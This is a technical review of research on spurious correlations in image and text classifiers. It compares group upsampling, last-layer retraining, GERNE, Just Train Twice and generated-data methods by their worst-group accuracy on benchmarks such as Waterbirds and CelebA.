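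The table gives worst-group accuracy for this method and three alternatives. The digit dataset is a version of Colored MNIST with 257 minority images. In UrbanCars-B, the network has to tell urban cars from country cars when the background is misleading.

| Training data | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, weighted by class | no | 81.2% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
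| All, weighted by group | yes | 90.0% | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| 10%: minority plus random majority | yes | 92.7% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| 10%: selected by score | no | 91.9% | 83.4% | 84.3% |

With a tenth of the data and no group labels, the selected sets did better than loss weighting by group on all three tasks. But on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, choosing majority examples at random did about as well. Most of the benefit there seems to come from the right mix of groups, and the scores mainly replace the missing group labels. On the digits, 10% of the data is about 5,300 images, so the random set is still 95% majority even after keeping every minority image. The strong correlation that remains probably explains its lower accuracy.

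Fazla and Hashemi kept the number of updates constant, so a network trained on a tenth of Waterbirds made 3,000 passes through that subset instead of 300. It trained on each minority image ten times as often as the loss-weighted network did, and still had a higher worst-group accuracy. Repeating images many times is therefore not harmful in itself, at least in a pretrained network with a strong L2 penalty like this one. It may do more damage when the network repeats minority images far more often than majority images.

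The comparison doesn't include upsampling by group, which would have shown this more directly. The loss weighting also differs slightly from the textbook method, because the program rescales the weights in each batch to sum to one. With batches of 128, about 22% of Waterbirds batches contain no waterbirds on land. In those batches, the other groups get all the weight, so waterbirds on land get less than a quarter of the weight overall.

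Keeping more data steadily reduced the advantage on Waterbirds. When majority examples were chosen at random, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.7% with 10% of the data to 86.6% with 40% and 81.5% with 80%. Training balanced the classes but not the groups, so each additional majority image brought back some of the correlation between bird and background. This is a reason to discard majority images when nothing else balances the groups, but it doesn't show that those images would do harm in group-balanced batches.

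The selection also depends on the first network learning little besides the shortcut, so it could fail on tasks like the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues, where a network learns both features at the same time.

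## Does balancing change the features or only the last layer?

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show which part of the network causes its errors. Asaad and colleagues attribute the errors to the features the network learns. If they are right, engineers need to train the whole network differently. If the features are sound and the final layer weights them badly, retraining only that layer would be enough.

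A "biased representation" can mean three different things, and each needs its own measurement:

| Statement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The attribute can be read from the features | Freeze the features and fit a linear classifier that predicts the attribute |
| The final layer uses the attribute | Refit the final layer on group-balanced data and see how much worst-group accuracy rises |
| The core feature is poorly learned | See how far worst-group accuracy still falls short after refitting |

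Suppose a network computes only two features. The bird feature is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the background feature is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. If the final layer adds the bird feature to twice the background feature, a waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and is misclassified. A final layer that ignores the background would classify it correctly using the same features, even though they still encode the background perfectly. But if the bird feature were correct for only 60% of the images in each group, no final layer could get more than 60% right in every group.

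### Refitting only the final layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a remedy that also serves as a measuring tool:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and a random subset of the same size from each other group.
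4. Compute the network's features for these examples and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets and average the weights.

The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, so a subset balanced across the four groups contains 532 images. The ResNet-50 network has 2,048 features, so a logistic regression could easily memorise these images. To prevent this, Kirichenko and colleagues use an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and sets many of them to exactly zero. They tune only the strength of this penalty.

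| Data set | ERM | ERM, then last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

These are worst-group accuracies. ERM and last-layer retraining use the same features, so the whole gain comes from retraining the final layer. Average accuracy fell by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA and by five on CivilComments, since the shortcut helps with majority examples.

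The data used to refit the last layer should be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly worse results when they refitted the layer on training images, and memorisation is a likely reason. If the network has memorised a waterbird on land, its features may separate that image from the landbirds through details that no new image shares, and the last layer would learn to rely on those details.

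### How well ERM learns the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the features more directly by training networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird matched the background in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They then evaluated the networks on ordinary images and on images of birds on a plain grey background.

| Agreement in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
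|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never trained on a minority image could recognise the birds once the background was removed. However, all three networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a final layer to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had not trained on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 92.9% after the whole network had trained on Waterbirds. Most of the useful features were present before training on Waterbirds, so the dataset is a poor test of how training changes features.

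Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the easy, spurious feature. The bottom half defines the label and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the task. When the halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the final layer on balanced data still gave high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the vehicles. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, refitting nearly matched a network trained on the bottom halves alone in all three tasks.

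ERM usually learned the core feature in these tests, though it tends to learn it late. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for this delay in a simplified network. The condition can't hold in group-balanced batches, which agrees with the results of Qiu and colleagues.

### The features of an upsampled network

Izmailov and colleagues also compared the features that different training methods produce. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with ERM, upsampling by class, upsampling by group or group DRO. (Their main text describes reweighting the loss, but according to the appendix they drew every group equally often, which is upsampling.) They then refitted every network's final layer on the same kind of group-balanced held-out data. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting, averaged over three runs for ERM and upsampling.

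| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 → 91.1 | 44.0 → 89.4 | 67.5 → 72.6 | 61.0 → 78.8 |
| Upsampling by group | 67.7 → 91.3 | 49.1 → 85.4 | 62.0 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 79.3 |
| Upsampling by group, early stopping | 77.4 → 90.7 | 83.7 → 89.8 | – | 74.7 → 77.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7 → 89.9 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 73.5 → 73.3 | 80.4 → 77.3 |

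The methods differ by more than 40 points on CelebA before the final layer is refitted, but mostly by only a few points afterwards. Training the whole network with upsampling never produced features more than half a point better than ERM's, so the benefit of upsampling was almost entirely in the final layer. An engineer with group labels for a few hundred held-out images could get the same benefit by training with ERM and refitting that layer, without labelling the groups in the training set.

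The harm was mostly in the final layer too. On MultiNLI, upsampling did 5.5 points worse than ERM before refitting that layer but only 1.0 point worse afterwards. On CelebA, the upsampled network scored 34.6 points lower when training continued than when it stopped early, and refitting reduced the gap to 4.4 points.

That remaining gap is the best evidence here that upsampling can damage features. Without early stopping, the upsampled CelebA network ended 4.0 points below ERM after refitting, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.9 points. It had trained on each blond man about 590 times, but the Waterbirds network had trained on each waterbird on land about 2,100 times and its features were no worse than ERM's, perhaps because they came largely from pretraining.

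None of this directly contradicts Asaad and colleagues, who compared upsampling with GERNE and not with ERM. Both upsampling and ERM could produce worse features than GERNE. Refitting the final layers of upsampled and GERNE networks on the same balanced data would show whether upsampling's features are worse, especially on bFFHQ, where GERNE's lead was largest.

How well the attribute can be predicted from the features is a poor guide to their quality. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with ERM, worst-group accuracy at predicting negation words from the features rose from 69.9% to 83.6%, while accuracy at predicting the label rose from 37.4% to 73.8%. On CelebA, by contrast, gender became harder to predict from many networks' features during training.

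Regularisation also acted mainly on the final layer. Among the CelebA networks trained with different L2 penalties, the one with no penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards. A strong penalty can therefore keep a classifier from using the shortcut without giving it better features.

### Why refitting seemed to work without balanced data

Last-layer retraining makes sense when the held-out data are balanced. More surprisingly, researchers found in 2023 that it could also raise worst-group accuracy when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

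Their first hypothesis combined two known effects. One is *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class move towards the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so a final layer fitted to collapsed features would favour them. The features of held-out examples don't collapse this way, and a logistic regression fitted to them should approach the max-margin classifier, which is fairer to minorities under some conditions.

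The evidence went against both parts. Hill and colleagues measured collapse as the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, which falls to zero when collapse is complete. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the ratio stayed well above zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The refitted layer also approached the max-margin classifier extremely slowly and hadn't reached it after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group was a poor guide to test accuracy on that group, with correlations between $-0.14$ and $0.53$.

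The slow convergence also limits how far the max-margin arguments about upsampling apply to a final layer in practice.

Hill and colleagues' second hypothesis was that the held-out data had been better balanced than the training data. To test this, they varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the two stages, and kept the total amount of data in each stage constant. Refitting clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. Worst-group accuracy after refitting was also close to that of ERM on data with the same balance. The average correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but weaker on CelebA and MultiNLI.

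Without balancing at either stage, refitting was no better than ERM on any of the four usual data sets. The earlier gains on Waterbirds came from using held-out images from the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced within each class. On CelebA and CivilComments, they came from training the networks with class-balanced upsampling for long enough to lose accuracy, so refitting had more lost accuracy to recover.

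Automatic Feature Reweighting balances the groups indirectly, without group labels. It weights each held-out example by $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label and $\gamma$ is a hyperparameter. At $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ gets about 25 times the weight of one with $\hat p = 0.9$. Since ERM makes most of its errors on minority examples, this raises their share of the loss.

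Hill and colleagues also found that group-balanced upsampling collapsed during long training of the whole network on CelebA and CivilComments, as class-balanced upsampling had. When they refitted only the final layer on CelebA, balancing the groups by subsampling consistently beat upsampling and loss weighting, whichever method had trained the network. The held-out set has only about 90 blond men, and upsampling draws each of them about 47 times as often as each non-blond woman. The features are frozen during refitting, so upsampling can't have damaged them here. The final layer itself does worse with many copies of a few examples, as the arguments about distinct examples would predict.

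### Features that vary more in small groups

Good average features can still serve one group worse than another. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features were spread after training with class balancing. For each group, they computed the covariance matrix of the features and took its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, which is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. They then compared the minority and majority groups within each class:

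$$\rho = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority})}{\lambda_1(\text{majority})}.$$

They call the difference *spectral imbalance*. The ratio was at least 1 for every class in all four data sets, except in one run for CelebA's non-blond class, whose two groups are nearly equal in size. In most cases, the class with the largest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups, and on CelebA and CivilComments this held in every run.

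A wider spread of features can cause errors if it moves examples across the decision boundary. If a group's features are normally distributed and centred two standard deviations from the boundary, about 2.3% of its examples fall on the wrong side. Doubling the variance without moving the centre raises this to 7.9%.

But the direction of greatest spread doesn't necessarily point towards the boundary, and a correlation doesn't show that the spread causes the gap. Sample size may also explain part of the difference, because estimates of the largest eigenvalue from few examples tend to be too high, and the smallest Waterbirds group has only 56. These networks were trained on balanced classes, so the measurements don't show whether group balancing would remove the imbalance.

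### Resampling before the network has any labels

*Self-supervised learning* trains a network's features without labels, so researchers can use it to study how resampling affects the features separately from the last layer. A common approach makes two altered versions of an image, for instance by cropping it differently, and trains the network to give both versions similar features. An engineer then fits a final layer using labels.

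In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) resampled the groups during this first stage. They started from random weights and always fitted the final layer on data subsampled to balance the groups. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor backgrounds as the spurious attribute. Spurious CIFAR-10 is Nagarajan and colleagues' version with coloured lines. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

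| Data set | Without resampling | Upsampling | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | +4.1 | +0.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 75.4% | −5.3 | −10.6 |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | +2.7 | +3.9 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | −19.4 | −14.4 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | −0.3 | +0.5 |

Upsampling raised CelebA to 81.6% but reduced spurious CIFAR-10 to about 24%, far below training without resampling. A balanced final layer could not make up for this loss, so resampling made the features worse on spurious CIFAR-10. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because subsampling also did badly there.

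The smaller changes are less reliable. Elsewhere in their paper, Hamidieh and colleagues report 80.7% for Colored MNIST without resampling. The gap between that figure and the baseline in the table is as large as the apparent effect of upsampling. On CelebA, changing the penalty on the final layer changed worst-group accuracy by up to 11 points.

Their explanation is that altering an image preserves the attribute better than the class. A crop may cut off most of a bird but leave plenty of water. To measure this, they trained classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and tested them on altered images. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% when the two groups had the same background but different kinds of bird, and 11.2% when they had the same kind of bird but different backgrounds.

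They then analysed an idealised version with four equally large groups. Consider two altered versions of the same image. Let $p_{both}$ be the probability that they seem to share both class and attribute, $p_{attr}$ only the attribute, $p_{class}$ only the class, and $p_{none}$ neither. Up to a common scale, the network learns two features with strengths

$$\text{attribute: } \sqrt{p_{both} + p_{attr} - p_{class} - p_{none}}, \qquad \text{class: } \sqrt{p_{both} + p_{class} - p_{attr} - p_{none}}.$$

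The attribute can become the stronger feature even when group sizes are equal. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.04, the strengths are 0.84 for the attribute and 0.65 for the class. These figures follow the paper's proof, because the paper switches the meaning of two symbols partway through.

Hamidieh and colleagues' conclusion that a max-margin final layer would then use the attribute doesn't follow if engineers fit the layer with labels on balanced data. All four combinations of class and attribute are present in that data, so any weight on the attribute lowers the margin of two groups, and the best weight is zero. In a real network, other variation could still obscure a weak class feature, which may be what happened on spurious CIFAR-10.

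These experiments are also consistent with the zero-gradient argument for classifiers, because self-supervised training has no label to predict. The background helps to match two versions of an image whatever the mix of groups.

### New images in place of copies

If copies of rare images add nothing new, an engineer could try to generate new ones. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) does this without group labels. It groups each class's training images into clusters with similar features, which often correspond to backgrounds or genders. It then adapts Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce images resembling each cluster. It adds generated images, mostly resembling rare clusters, to the training set, and afterwards refits the final layer on a second generated set balanced across clusters.

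In one comparison, they trained a network on the original data and then refitted its final layer in two ways. Both refits used the same clusters and the same number of images. This comparison used a version of MetaShift with different backgrounds from the one above.

| Images for refitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 80.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| Generated images | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |

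Generated images may do better than real ones mainly because the network has not seen them before. It had already trained on the real images, and Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reusing training images works badly. Luo and colleagues instead attribute the difference to which real images happen to remain after subsampling.

Held-out real images with true group labels did better than the generated images on Waterbirds, at 89.7%. On CelebA they reached only 62.8%, while Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% with the same type of network. Luo and colleagues had left out the L1 penalty and the averaging over ten subsets, so the generated images beat a weakened version of the method on CelebA.

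Adding generated images to the training set seems to improve the features too. When the final layer was refitted on real held-out data in both cases, the images raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 18.5 on CelebA and 7.9 on MetaShift. These gains are much larger than those Izmailov and colleagues found for upsampling. However, accuracy on CelebA rose from 62.8% to only about 81%, which is less than careful refitting achieved with plain ERM features. Some of the improvement may therefore come from features that are easier for a simple final layer to use.

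The complete method reached 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. Generating too few images can hurt performance. With only two per group of similar clusters, refitting on MetaShift gave 62.6%, slightly worse than the 64.2% from ERM. The method also needs much more computation than upsampling, since adapting the generator to CelebA took about 128 GPU-hours.

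## Giving minority groups more than an equal share

Repeated minority images lose their effect once a network has memorised them. An engineer could try to compensate by giving minority groups more than an equal share of the training. GERNE, which Asaad and colleagues propose as an alternative to upsampling by group, can do this. With other settings, it reproduces class-balanced training or gives each group an equal share.

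### Two batches and one update

GERNE draws two batches at every step. Both contain each class equally often, but the mix of attributes within a class differs. The *biased batch* has the same mix as the training data, and the *less biased batch* is closer to an even one. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the biased batch are on water, and in the less biased batch the figure might be 72.5%. The program computes the gradient of the average loss on each batch, $g_b$ and $g_{lb}$, and updates the model's weights with

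$$g_{ext} = g_{lb} + \beta\,(g_{lb} - g_b).$$

Asaad and colleagues assume that the difference between the two gradients points away from the shortcut. The *extrapolation factor* $\beta$ sets how far the update goes in that direction. In the logistic model from earlier, the gradient on the background's weight starts at $-0.45$ for the biased batch and $-0.225$ for the less biased one. With $\beta = 0$ the update still moves towards the shortcut, with $\beta = 1$ the combined gradient is zero, and with $\beta = 2$ it is $+0.225$, which pushes the weight the opposite way.

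The same arithmetic works for the mix of groups. Let $\alpha$ be the share of a class that has a certain attribute value in the training data, and let $A$ be the number of attribute values. A setting $c$, between 0 and 1, fixes the share in the less biased batch at $\alpha + c(1/A - \alpha)$. Gradients are averages over examples, so combining gradients combines the shares in the same way:

$$p_{ext} = p_{lb} + \beta\,(p_{lb} - p_b) = \alpha + c(\beta+1)\left(\frac1A - \alpha\right).$$

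On average, GERNE's update is therefore the same as the update from a single batch with the mix $p_{ext}$. The parameters $c$ and $\beta$ affect this mix only through the product $c(\beta+1)$. When the product is 0, GERNE has the same expected loss as class-balanced ERM. When it is 1, every group has an equal share, and when it is above 1, the minority groups have more than an equal share. Upsampling by group is the special case $c = 1$, $\beta = 0$.

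For the version of Colored MNIST with the fewest minority images, $\alpha = 0.995$ for a digit's usual colour and $A = 10$. With $c = 0.5$, the usual colour's share is $0.995 - 0.4475(\beta+1)$:

| $\beta$ | Share of the usual colour | Share of each other colour | Best accuracy from colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99.5% | 0.06% | 99.5% |
| 0 | 55% | 5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 1% | 11% | 11% |
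| 1.22 | about 0% | 11% | 11% |

### The evidence for going past equality

Asaad and colleagues trained models at the first four of these settings. The rise in test accuracy from $\beta = 0$ to $\beta = 1$, described earlier, doesn't show that going past equal shares helps, because $\beta = 1$ only brings the mix to equal shares, as upsampling by group does. They report that training fluctuated more at $\beta = 1.2$, the only setting they trained past equality. In an earlier version of the paper, they advise starting at equal shares ($c = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$) and suggest only that over-representing minority groups might help.

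Training diverged when $\beta$ was above 1.22, because the usual colour's share became negative. At $\beta = 1.3$, for example, the formula gives a share of $-3.4\%$. The model can then lower the total loss without limit by getting majority images ever more wrong. A smaller $c$ raises the limit on $\beta$, to about 10 at $c = 0.1$, but doesn't let minority groups be over-represented any further, because the mix depends only on $c(\beta+1)$.

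Another experiment, in which Asaad and colleagues trained GERNE without group labels, seems to favour a larger minority share. They first trained a model on class-balanced but otherwise biased batches and used it to classify the training images. For each digit, they put the images with the least confident predictions into a "pseudo-minority" group and the rest into a "pseudo-majority" group. The best values of $\beta$ were between about 2.2 and 2.8. If $c$ was again 0.5, the pseudo-minority images filled 80% to 95% of each digit's share of the batch.

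But with ten colours, equal shares mean that 90% of each digit's images have an unusual colour. If the pseudo-minority group contains only true minority images, this corresponds to $\beta = 2.6$, which is inside the range, so the result is compatible with equal shares being best. $\beta$ was also chosen by its accuracy on the test images, so small differences between settings may be partly luck.

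Extrapolation can give the true minority a larger share of the training weight than resampling can. Suppose 40% of the pseudo-minority images are true minority images, and almost none of the pseudo-majority images are. Resampling the two groups cannot raise the true minority above 40% of a batch. Multiplying the pseudo-minority loss by 1.5 and the pseudo-majority loss by $-0.5$ raises the true minority's share of the total weight to about 60%. Asaad and colleagues prove that a suitable $\beta$ can produce mixes like this. However, the negative factor brings back the risk of divergence, because the model can lower the total loss by misclassifying pseudo-majority images.

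Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) later applied GERNE to medical images in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, training a network to detect tumours in small patches of microscope images. Tumour patches tend to contain more tissue, so the amount of tissue is a spurious attribute. When they classed patches with less than 3% tissue coverage as low-tissue, GERNE raised worst-group accuracy from 69.5% to 76.4% compared with ERM, but accuracy averaged over the two classes fell from 92.9% to 88.6%. They did not test upsampling by group, so the gain could come from ordinary balancing. Choosing the ERM model by worst-group accuracy instead of class-averaged accuracy had already raised its worst-group accuracy from 48.9% to 69.5%.

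### Noise as a possible advantage

GERNE can have the same expected loss as a simpler method and still train differently, because its updates vary more from batch to batch. Asaad and colleagues argue that this variation helps the model escape *sharp minima*, solutions where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Many researchers associate sharp minima with poor generalisation.

They compare GERNE with a scheme that draws one batch with the same mix as GERNE's less biased batch. It then weights the average losses of the majority and minority so that its expected loss equals GERNE's. The derivation makes several assumptions:

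- There are two classes of equal size and two attribute values, and the engineer knows the attribute of every training example.
- The correlation is so strong that the biased batch contains practically no minority examples.
- The best results come from over-representing the minority early in training, so the model overfits the minority first. Its loss on minority examples is then close to zero and hardly varies.
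- The model's loss on majority examples continues to vary, even as their share approaches zero.

Let $V$ be the variance of the average loss over a batch that contains only majority examples, and let $w = 1 - c(\beta+1)/2$ be the majority's share of the expected loss. The variances are then

$$\text{sampling and weighting: } \frac{w^2}{1-c/2}\,V, \qquad \text{GERNE: at least } \left((1+\beta)\sqrt{1-c/2} - \beta\right)^2 V.$$

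GERNE reaches its minimum only if its two batches share as many majority examples as possible. The published algorithm draws them separately. If they are independent, the variance is $\left[(1+\beta)^2(1-c/2) + \beta^2\right]V$, which is far larger. For $c = 0.5$:

| $\beta$ | Majority's share | Sampling and weighting | GERNE, minimum | GERNE, independent batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.33 V | 0.54 V | 4 V |
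| 2 | 25% | 0.08 V | 0.36 V | 10.75 V |
| 3 | 0% | 0 | 0.22 V | 21 V |

So GERNE keeps more variance, but it isn't clear that this helps. At $\beta = 3$, majority examples have no effect on the average update and only add noise to individual updates. In An and colleagues' example, similar noise moved a model from the right solution to the wrong one. It may also have made training fluctuate at $\beta = 1.2$ on Colored MNIST.

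Asaad and colleagues call this comparison an ablation study, but it consists only of the derivation, and no experiment isolates the effect of the variance. A simple test would compare $c = 1$, $\beta = 0$ with $c = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$. Both settings give equal shares, so if they also use the same number of examples per update, any difference in accuracy would have to come from the noise.

### Learning the opposite shortcut

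When minority groups get more than an equal share, the spurious attribute predicts the class again, but in the opposite direction. Suppose an engineer trains on Waterbirds with only 25% of each class on its usual background. Three quarters of the waterbirds in a batch are then on land and three quarters of the landbirds are on water, so the rule "land means waterbird" is right 75% of the time. In the logistic model, the starting gradient on the background's weight is $+0.25$, so training makes the weight negative and the model begins to learn this reversed rule. Its errors on new images would then fall mainly on the former majority groups.

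Colored MNIST is a lenient test of this. Even if no digit ever appeared in its usual colour, each colour would rule out only one of the ten digits, and the best rule based on colour would be right 11% of the time. With two classes and two attribute values, the same extreme would make the attribute a perfect predictor of the label.

Worst-group accuracy and group-balanced accuracy would both reveal a reversed shortcut, but accuracy on minority images alone would go up, because the reversed rule is right for exactly those images. Asaad and colleagues report only minority accuracy on bFFHQ, the two-class data set on which GERNE had its 13-point lead over upsampling. Part of that lead could therefore come from over-representing young men and old women, at the expense of the majority groups.

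There is also a reason why going past equality might help. If the majority's share is $p$, the gradient on the attribute's weight is

$$-\left[p\,r_{maj} - (1-p)\,r_{min}\right],$$

where $r$ is again one minus the average probability of the right label. In the earlier example, memorisation had reduced $r_{min}$ to 0.01 while $r_{maj}$ was 0.2, and equal shares pushed the model back towards the shortcut. A majority share of about 5% would bring this gradient to zero.

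However, the same mix is badly wrong at the start of training, when both values of $r$ are 0.5 and a majority share of 5% gives a gradient of $+0.45$. This gradient is as strong as the one towards the original shortcut at 95% agreement, but in the opposite direction. The right amount of over-representation therefore depends on how much the model has memorised so far, and no fixed $\beta$ suits the whole run. Asaad and colleagues conclude from their ablation that it is important to steer training away from the bias early, especially when the model is likely to overfit the minority, though they name adjusting $\beta$ during training as future work. In the simple model used here, equal shares are enough early on, and any need for a larger minority share arises later.

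Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, give independent support for going past equality when data are scarce. They analysed last-layer retraining with loss weights on two normally distributed classes of unequal size. There was no spurious attribute. Rearranged slightly, their formula for the rare class's best weight, relative to the common class, is

$$\rho = \frac{n_{maj} - d/2}{n_{min} - d/2},$$

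where $n_{maj}$ and $n_{min}$ are the class sizes and $d$ is the number of features. It is as if each class had lost $d/2$ examples, which costs the smaller class proportionally more. With 800 common examples, 200 rare ones and 200 features, the best weight is 7, whereas the ordinary ratio of class sizes is 4. If the rare class has fewer than $d/2$ examples, no weight is large enough to make the two error rates equal.

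Giving minority groups more than an equal share can bring only a small gain, though. If each class's centre lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, their equations give the worse class an error of 9.4% without weights, 5.65% at a weight of 4 and 5.51% at a weight of 7. The best weight was also larger with fewer images when they refitted the final layer of a network that classified celebrities' hair as straight or not.

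The best factor is also often hard to find in practice, according to *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022). Hill and colleagues note that an even mix of groups is often close to optimal for last-layer retraining, though it may not be the best.

### Just Train Twice and its tuned factor

The engineer also chooses the amount of upweighting in *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). JTT trains a first model for $T$ passes through the data. The examples this model misclassifies form the *error set*. JTT then trains a second model on data that contain each example in the error set $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

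Liu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ rather than calculating it from group sizes. They try several values of $T$ and $\lambda$, along with learning rates and L2 penalties, and keep the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows their choices and how well the error set captured the group on which ERM did worst.

| Data set | $T$ | $\lambda$ | Part of the worst group in the error set | Worst group's share of the error set |
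|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 96.9% | 7.8% |

On the two text data sets they tried only 4, 5 and 6, so the best factor may have been larger still.

On Waterbirds, repeating the error set 100 times nearly removes the correlation between bird type and background but does not reverse it, because of the mix of images in the set. Based on the published rates, the error set held roughly 49 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. After the repetition, waterbirds make up about 68% of the images with water and 56% of those with land, compared with 85% and 2% in the original data.

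The waterbirds on water belong to a majority group, but including them in the error set helps because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Accuracy fell only to 86% when they instead replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular images.

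Upsampling the true minority images instead of JTT's error set gave a worst-group accuracy of only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. Both results were still better than ERM's 72.6% and 47.2%. In *Just Mix Once*, Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive oversampling of the minority. Their method, which blends a minority image with a majority image of the same class, reached 86.1% and 85.6% with the same group information.

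The overall accuracies allow a partial check of that explanation. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report an average of 96.7%. Waterbirds on water carry 22% of this average, so if they had been the worst group, at 75.9%, the average could not have exceeded 94.7%. Landbirds on land carry even more. The worst group must therefore have been a minority group, which is not what a reversed shortcut would produce. (Giannone and colleagues list the average for this run as 92.8%, which would leave the question open.)

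The averages on CelebA don't establish the cause, but the class sizes suggest one. Nearly all the minority images are of non-blond women, who outnumber blond men by 52 to 1. Repeating both groups 50 times would reduce blond people from 15% of the data to 2.5%, and 99.4% of the women would be non-blond. Classifying almost any woman as non-blond would then give the model a low training error. Liu and colleagues also point to the imbalance between classes, and note that an engineer who knows the true groups can weight each one separately.

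JTT depends heavily on the validation labels used to tune it. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than for ERM tuned by worst-group accuracy. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set was enough to tune JTT well, but with a twentieth, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%. A twentieth is about 60 images, and only six or seven of them would show waterbirds on land, so one or two lucky predictions could determine which upsampling factor scores best. Qiu and colleagues list having to choose this factor as one of the inherent weaknesses of two-stage methods.

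Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, tried to remove the need for group labels in validation. Their method also upsamples a first model's mistakes by a chosen factor, but it continues training the same network and stops when the class accuracies are closest together. Doing without these labels lowered worst-group accuracy little, if at all, on the usual data sets. They prove that group accuracies can be similar only if class accuracies are, but similar class accuracies don't guarantee similar group accuracies. For example, if the validation data have the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, a model that uses only the background is 95% accurate on both landbirds and waterbirds, even though its worst-group accuracy is zero.

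## What the debiasing benchmarks show

On published benchmarks, upsampling by group usually scores well above ERM and somewhat below the newest debiasing method. Both gaps vary widely from paper to paper, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers tuned and selected their models.

### Simple balancing against well-tuned ERM

Idrissi and colleagues made the case for simple balancing by giving every method the same extensive tuning. They used pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, L2 penalty and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They kept the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so even ERM benefited from group labels, though only in validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy on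 the test sets.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Upsampling by class | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
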